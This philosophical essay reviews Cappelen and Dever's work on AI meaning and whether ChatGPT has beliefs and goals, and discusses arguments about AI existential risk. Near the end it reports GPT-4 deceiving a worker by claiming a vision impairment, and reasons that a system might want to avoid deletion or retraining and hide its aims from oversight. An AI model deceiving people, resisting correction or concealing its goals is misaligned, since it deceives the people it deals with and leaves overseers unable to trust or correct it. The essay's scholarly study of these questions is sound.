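The 2021 strategy was to extend human theories of content to fit AI. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider the possibility that AI systems have contents we lack and get them in ways that we don't. Suppose lifespans are falling in some community and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and finds a factor that connects some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease we already know, or it might fit none of our categories, and then we would have no way to say what the system has found. An output in English wouldn't rule this out, because the system could be using our words to express its own contents.

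Matti Eklund starts from their discussion but separates this issue from whether AI systems really use language. We can assume that they have a language and ask how its meanings would relate to ours.

Cappelen and Dever reuse much of the paper in chapter 8 of *Going Whole Hog* and add possible evidence of alien content. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. One neuron seemed to respond to truth, skin or sun, and only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of what a neuron did. Cappelen and Dever say that this doesn't straightforwardly show alien content. As externalists, they have to be cautious here, because they think we can't read content off the activity of neurons alone.

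If an AI did have alien content, we couldn't translate it, but they think we could still communicate with the AI in one of two ways. *Bridging* means finding a content of our own that is close enough. For example, a description of a painting leaves a lot out but still conveys part of what it shows. Sometimes we can find a content that does a similar job, as when we replace "ouch", which expresses pain, with "I am in pain", which reports it.

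*Integration* means acquiring the alien content ourselves. Defining a new word, "gloobish", as "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes" wouldn't be enough, because we would understand the feature no better than before. We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as a person can use "arthritis" to mean arthritis by deferring to doctors. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer to an AI in this way, because deferring may involve thinking that the AI knows more than we do, and AI systems may not have knowledge as we understand it.

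This doubt seems out of place in *Going Whole Hog*, where they argue that language models do have knowledge. The chapter even keeps a passage from the earlier paper saying that familiar AI systems have "nothing like desires". If the rest of the book is right, deferring to a language model should be easier than the chapter suggests.

In both works, existential risk is now one of the reasons to care about content. Cappelen and Dever imagine trying to build a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics into an AI, forbidding it to injure humans or let them come to harm. If the AI has no concept of injury or harm, we can't give it that instruction. They conclude that settling whether its contents are alien is "a requirement on even thinking about the alignment issue". They don't think alien content would make alignment hopeless, because we might find an alien concept suitably related to harm,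 for instance by checking whether facts about human flourishing help determine it.

The requirement is too strong as they state it. Developers can train a system to avoid harmful behaviour without instructing it to, and a self-driving car can learn not to hit pedestrians whether or not it has our concept of a pedestrian. But a weaker version of the claim is plausible, because what the system learned to avoid in training might differ from harm in new situations, and we would like to know that in advance. Even shared content wouldn't be enough for safety, since an AI could understand "harm" as we do and not care about it.

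### Objections and replies

In chapter 2 of *Making AI Intelligible*, an imaginary AI developer named Alfred argues with a philosopher. Alfred thinks that all talk of AI systems saying things is loose talk. He suggests that when a program for checking moles prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", the programmer is speaking. The philosopher replies that a perverse programmer could change the message to "Subject is guilty of second degree murder", and then the program would be a very bad murder detector. Alfred retreats to the view that the outputs only serve to get doctors to operate at the right times. Cappelen and Dever say they haven't refuted him.

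In the last chapter, they return to Alfred with a better version of his position, that a stop sign detector's output may have no content and just be *evidence* of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire. They answer that we can't take the detector's reliability for granted. Small changes to a photograph, some of them invisible to us, can make such a system fail, which suggests that it responds to some obscure pattern that happened to accompany stop signs in training. This is a real problem for Alfred, and for them too. Their theory lets us call the failures mistakes, because training made the output about stop signs, but it doesn't make the output any more trustworthy.

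Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, uses the book's own theory to argue that the outputs of language models such as GPT-4 don't currently mean anything. Kim accepts, for the sake of argument, Williamson's principle as modified by Cappelen and Dever. *Going Whole Hog* suggests a reply. Cappelen and Dever start there from the observation that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is the capital of France, and they are far more confident of this than of any philosophical theory. If their 2021 principle implied that ChatGPT tells us nothing, they would presumably give up the principle.

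Reviewers have paid more attention to the book's method. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing *Making AI Intelligible* for *Philosophical Quarterly*, says the book starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences, and makes "high-level, framework observations" about how to explain this. This is a fair description, so Lucie's bank couldn't use the book to work out what SmartCredit's outputs mean. Cappelen and Dever had already called their goals modest and warned readers not to expect a detailed new theory of meaning. Their later work on alien content gives a reason to be careful with the premise, since outputs can seem to have the same contents as human sentences without having them.

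Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, credits Cappelen and Dever with a thorough analysis of a wide range of philosophical frameworks. Using so many raises a difficulty, because philosophers often treat these frameworks as rivals. Cappelen and Dever answer that there may be many ways for things to get content, and that they don't endorse any of the frameworks but only want to show how to adapt them. So even if every adaptation works, they will have shown that externalist accounts of AI content are possible, but not that SmartCredit's outputs actually have the content those accounts describe.

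The most serious disagreement is about intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have them. They also reject an externalist reply that appeals to deference. For Kripke, too, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. Cappelen and Dever treat that intention as a human detail to abstract away from, and their critics can answer that there is no reference without it.

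In *LMs and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) notes that Cappelen has argued elsewhere, with Max Deutsch, that reference doesn't depend on deferring to a community even for humans. If so, the lack of such an attitude doesn't prevent a language model's words from referring. Cappelen and Dever now call their approach to language models "hyper-externalist" in the title of their chapter for *Communicating with AI*. A strong enough externalism would allow a model's words to keep the meanings they have in human language, whatever the model intends, if anything. But its defenders would have to explain why the same isn't true of a monkey that happens to type a line of Shakespeare. In the dialogue with Alfred, the philosopher says that the sentence means something but the monkey has said nothing.

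## Whether language models have beliefs and goals, and what that adds to arguments about risk

ChatGPT seems to answer our questions. If we ask it for the capital of France, it tells us Paris. Cappelen and Dever think this ordinary observation is a better starting point than any theory of meaning or mind, and in *Going Whole Hog* they use it to argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals. Their conclusion would matter to arguments about AI risk that depend on what AI systems will want.

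### The Hog Argument

The argument has two premises. The *Observation Premise* is that ChatGPT understands and answers our questions, makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes. The *Holistic Network Premise* is a list of links between mental features. If something has one feature, we can reasonably infer that it has the next.

To illustrate each step of the argument, suppose we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answers "Paris." To understand the question, ChatGPT must know what "capital" and "France" mean and how the words of the sentence combine. It also answers many other questions about France correctly, and anything that does so reliably knows things about the subject. So it knows that Paris is the capital, and because knowing something entails believing it, ChatGPT believes this too. Answering is a speech act, and therefore an action. Actions have intentions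 behind them, so ChatGPT intended to tell us the capital, and it had the goal of doing what it intended. Finally, it chose an answer that suited both the question and the goal, so it can reason.

Cappelen and Dever later add desire to the list, arguing that if beliefs and desires together produce action, then something that has beliefs and acts probably has desires too. They deny that desire requires pleasure. Their counterexample is Josh (presumably Dever), who wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it.

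The goal at the end of this chain is modest. ChatGPT wants to tell us the capital of France, but this doesn't show what it wants once the conversation is over. Cappelen and Dever think training can produce longer-lasting goals, and that reinforcement learning has presumably given ChatGPT a persistent goal of answering users helpfully.

### Why the argument is evidential

*Functionalists* think a state is a belief because of what it does, such as combining with desires to produce action. Some readers took the Hog Argument for a crude version of functionalism, but Cappelen and Dever reply that they are offering evidence, not a theory of what minds are. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent man standing there doesn't make us less confident.

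Cappelen and Dever treat John Searle's Chinese Room in the same way. In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up the replies. At most, the story shows that good answers can come from something that doesn't understand them. Cappelen and Dever can accept that, because they never said the evidence was infallible.

They argue that humans are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate they would put at well over 99%. We don't mistake refrigerators for people, and the early chatbot ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. But we built this record mostly on people, animals and ordinary objects, none of which had learned to write by imitating an enormous quantity of human text. A system trained that way would probably sound as if it had beliefs whether or not it had any, so how it sounds is weaker evidence of belief than it would be for a person.

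Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of the book. They think questions about consciousness are too hard, that the word may not pick out any single thing, and that we can study belief and planning without addressing it, as people do with animals. After giving these reasons, they promise not to use the word again except in quotations.

### Autocomplete, loose talk and pretence

Many sceptics say that ChatGPT is just autocomplete, which Cappelen and Dever call the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might say that text prediction explains everything ChatGPT does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that ChatGPT understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed without argument that ChatGPT doesn't understand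 them.

The sceptic can respond by explaining only what both sides accept, that ChatGPT produces certain words. If text prediction fully explains those words, perhaps we don't need understanding to explain them. The best reply is that neurons may fully explain our words too, and we don't conclude that we understand nothing.

Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean it literally when they say that ChatGPT answered them. They imagine how speakers would respond if challenged. A man who says his refrigerator is angry will quickly admit that he only means the ice machine is broken. A woman who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it, and may add that it gave her several options. We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question, which would be odd if "answered" were literal for one and loose for the other.

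Mallory (2023) suggests that users are pretending, as children do when they treat a stick as a sword. But children tire of the game and stop, and if the stick breaks they can decide whether the sword has broken too. We have no such freedom with ChatGPT. When it produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", we never decide that it has asked about our favourite Hitchcock film. These replies are convincing about what users think, but they don't show that users are right.

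### Hallucinations and other failures

When asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 replied that Dave Yeates had walked across at low tide in 1975, in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. When Cappelen and Dever then asked whether anyone could walk across, it answered that no one could because the water was too deep. Critics conclude from such cases that the model didn't understand its good answers either.

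Cappelen and Dever reply that people are unreliable too. An eight-year-old may contradict himself, make things up, or say he has been in a helicopter when asked for the capital of Missouri, but we don't doubt that he has beliefs. They also suggest an explanation for ChatGPT's answer about Dave Yeates. The question falsely presupposes that someone has walked across the Channel, and ChatGPT may want so badly to do what we ask that it produces nonsense when there is no true answer.

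This explanation is neat, but it assumes that ChatGPT has desires in order to defend the claim that it does. That is legitimate if it leads to correct predictions. For instance, ChatGPT should invent less when we make clear that "nobody has done this" would be a welcome answer.

They give a similar explanation for failures of planning. In one study, an early model solved 1% of simple puzzles about stacking blocks, while humans solved 78%. Perhaps the model couldn't plan, or perhaps it could but kept forgetting where the blocks were. ChatGPT 3.5 already did substantially better, so an argument that depends on a low score may soon be outdated.

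### The Game of Lacks

Other critics name something that ChatGPT lacks and argue that nothing can have a mind without it. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Game of Lacks" and respond to eight such arguments. They can reply that the missing thing isn't necessary, or that ChatGPT has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. They also like to turn the argument around, treating evidence that ChatGPT has a mind as evidence that it has the supposedly missing thing. Suppose we have strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and somebody who is only guessing objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. We should conclude that Smith does own a gun.

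One thing language models are said to lack is *semantic grounding*, a connection between words and the things they stand for. Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two English speakers and learns to predict their replies. It has never seen the things they talk about, and it couldn't pick them out if it did. Cappelen and Dever think it is far too demanding to require that a speaker has seen such things or could pick them out. They argue that the writing ChatGPT learned from could connect it to the world, just as other people's words connect a child to Leeds before she has been there. They also give the octopus example little weight as evidence, because few people have thought about it, while there have been billions of real conversations with ChatGPT.

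Cappelen and Dever reply to Murray Shanahan's argument from embodiment that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them using evidence from the world. They told ChatGPT about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 were large and red and one was small and blue. It was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random would be red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. Being told something is one way of getting evidence, even if, as Shanahan might say, ChatGPT had received only more text. A person could also look in the bag and discover that the description was wrong. ChatGPT's inability to do this affects how much it can know about marbles, but not whether it has beliefs about them.

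The round about *internal representations* is more surprising. Suppose four people run a race with exactly one tie, between two of them. There are six ways to choose the pair and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so there are 36 possible results. Claude, Anthropic's model, can give this answer without showing any steps. Cappelen and Dever don't think we need to find the steps inside the network. A person can follow the rules of grammar by using shortcuts that those rules have shaped, and a study of their brain might find only the shortcuts. Finding something inside the network wouldn't be enough either. If researchers work out which image most excites a unit, and it looks like a dog's snout, the researchers have supplied that label, and something else has to make the unit's activity represent snouts.

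### Where the critics get off

Most critics of the argument reject the Observation Premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless, must deny that ChatGPT has told us anything about Paris. They agree with Cappelen and Dever that saying something requires intentions, but conclude that language models say nothing because they have no intentions. Emma Borg (2025) accepts that the outputs are meaningful but denies that they are assertions, because language models aim at plausibility rather than truth. Butlin and Viebahn (2023) also deny that language models can make assertions. They argue that a speaker can make assertions only if others can penalise it for breaking the rules, and that language models can't be penalised because nothing is good or bad for them.

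In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein can accept that ChatGPT answers questions, but they doubt the steps from there to belief, intention and goals. They check whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of mind. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this and other studies that language models have robust internal representations. But they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and that the evidence for those is suggestive but inconclusive.

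Their caution seems right about goals, because the doubts add up even if each step is reasonable by itself. If we were 90% confident of each of the four steps from answering to action, intention, goals and reasoning, and the doubts were independent, we should be only about 66% confident of the last. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the doubts aren't independent, because the features support each other.

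### What changed between 2021 and 2025

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever wrote that AI systems arguably lack beliefs and desires. By 2025 they were ascribing both to ChatGPT. The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because the book's main example was SmartCredit, which only produced credit scores. One could consistently say that ChatGPT has beliefs and SmartCredit doesn't.

Their method changed more. In 2021 they used externalist theories to explain how an AI's outputs could have content. In 2025 they rejected the search for such a theory as a test of whether language models can refer: "We no longer think that's the way to approach these issues." They now treat it as a fact that ChatGPT can talk about Paris, and say that this supports externalism. The drawback of the new method is that no theory of content is likely to convince them that an AI's outputs are meaningless.

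In 2021 they said that explaining AI by investigating its computational structure was bound to fail. They now allow that such research could contribute to a philosophical argument about what a model thinks, but they still refuse to infer content or thought directly from a system's computations.

Cappelen and Dever again remove the human details from a theory, in this case a theory of how things come to have aims. A heart has the aim of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that did, and a juicer has the aim of extracting juice because somebody designed it to. Neither explanation fits ChatGPT very well. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training can also create aims, because it strengthens connections that score well and weakens those that don't. They conclude that ChatGPT aims at truth, since it learned from people who were mostly trying to write the truth.

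This account may support a different conclusion. In the first stage of training, a connection scores well if it helps to predict the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. If success in training determines a system's aims, the more obvious aim is to produce likely text, which is close to what Borg says. Later training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate false answers highly. On this theory, an AI's goals could easily differ from what its developers intended.

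### Whether the anti-safety argument needs goals

Many discussions of AI risk use two ideas that Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI might have a terrible or pointless goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that neither idea bears on their discussion.

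The anti-safety argument in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" doesn't logically depend on AI having goals, because its premises are about power and failure. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT is just autocomplete still has to answer it. An AI without any goals could run a country's hospitals and make a mistake that killed 10,000 people, and if a safety measure had persuaded other countries to use the same system, the mistake could kill many more.

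Goals do matter to whether the premises are true. Cappelen and colleagues introduce the danger by saying that a superhuman AI could use its abilities to achieve "any kind of goal", which sounds much like the orthogonality thesis. Their suggestion that a superintelligence might ignore us as we ignore ants is a guess about what it would care about.

*Going Whole Hog* contains the beginnings of a case for instrumental convergence, though Cappelen and Dever don't present it as one. They say we could thwart ChatGPT's desire to answer questions by deleting ChatGPT or retraining it to behave differently. A system that wanted to answer questions, and knew that deletion or retraining could thwart that desire, would have a reason to avoid both.

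If AI systems do have goals, the anti-safety argument may be weaker. As an example of how people describe language models, Cappelen and Dever quote a report about GPT-4. According to the report, GPT-4 wanted a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out robots, and when he asked whether it was a robot, it said it had a vision impairment. If we take this literally, GPT-4 meant to deceive him. A more capable agent might hide its aims in the way Sterri and Skjelbred warn of, and the Comparison premise would then be false.

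### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a simpler argument for AI risk. Its first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and its second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

| Survival story | What saves us | Main difficulty | What to do |
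|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race that no one of them can stop | Use accidents to win a ban |
| Alignment | The goals of AI systems keep them from destroying us | Resources are scarce, and humans plan to control AI | Cooperate with AI systems |
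| Oversight | We detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying us | Safety mechanisms can't be reliable enough | Prevent accidents and monitor AI systems |

They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and they consider the next few thousand years. They estimate the risk by asking how likely each layer of protection is to work if the earlier ones have failed. If that chance were 50% for each of the four layers, the chance of destruction would be about 6%. Getting it below 1% would take slightly over 68% for each layer. They think an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. Sixty-eight percent may not sound unreasonable, but someone who relies on neither plateau would need about 90% for both alignment and oversight.

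Unlike the Climb paper, this one defines two of its possibilities by the goals of AI systems. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if AI systems can't easily have beliefs and desires, it becomes less clear what would make them safe. The classification also has no obvious place for an extremely powerful AI that has no goals and that nobody misuses. We would survive, but not because of the AI's goals or our ability to detect bad ones.

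In footnotes to their December 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals literally, and that a system's environment helps determine its goals. They don't say which of them it is, but it is probably Cappelen. If they are right about the environment, two internally identical systems could have different goals. That would make oversight harder than it looks, because inspectors would need to know a system's history and surroundings as well as its code.

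The advice to cooperate with AI systems also makes most sense if they have desires, since there is no point in offering incentives to a system that doesn't want anything. *AI Survival Stories* recommends creating conditions in which AI systems are happy to coexist with us. Cappelen and Dever similarly recommend social arrangements that give AI systems reasons to behave well, like the ones we have for people.

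### Accidents and bans

Cappelen and Hawthorne's proposal to use accidents to win a ban fits poorly with the Climb paper from a year earlier. In footnote 14 of that paper, Cappelen and colleagues called it "somewhat naive" to hope that one severe failure would end all climbing.

The two positions are compatible, because one can think a ban is unlikely and still want to make the most of any chance to get one. *AI Survival Stories* lists serious obstacles to a ban, including the difficulty of getting people to agree that AI is an existential threat. The proposal also does not require that only a severe accident would lead to a ban. If small accidents persuaded people just as well, the proposal would support the anti-safety argument, since withholding safety measures would bring a smaller accident and an equal chance of a ban.

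But a slight difference in persuasiveness would reverse that conclusion. Suppose a small accident kills 10,000 people and a large one kills a million, a ban prevents all further deaths, and without a ban AI eventually kills all eight billion of us. The large accident kills 990,000 more people at first, but it still leads to fewer expected deaths if it raises the chance of a ban by over about 1 in 8,000 more than the small one does. So the hope in footnote 14 is a problem for the anti-safety argument even if it is unlikely to come true.
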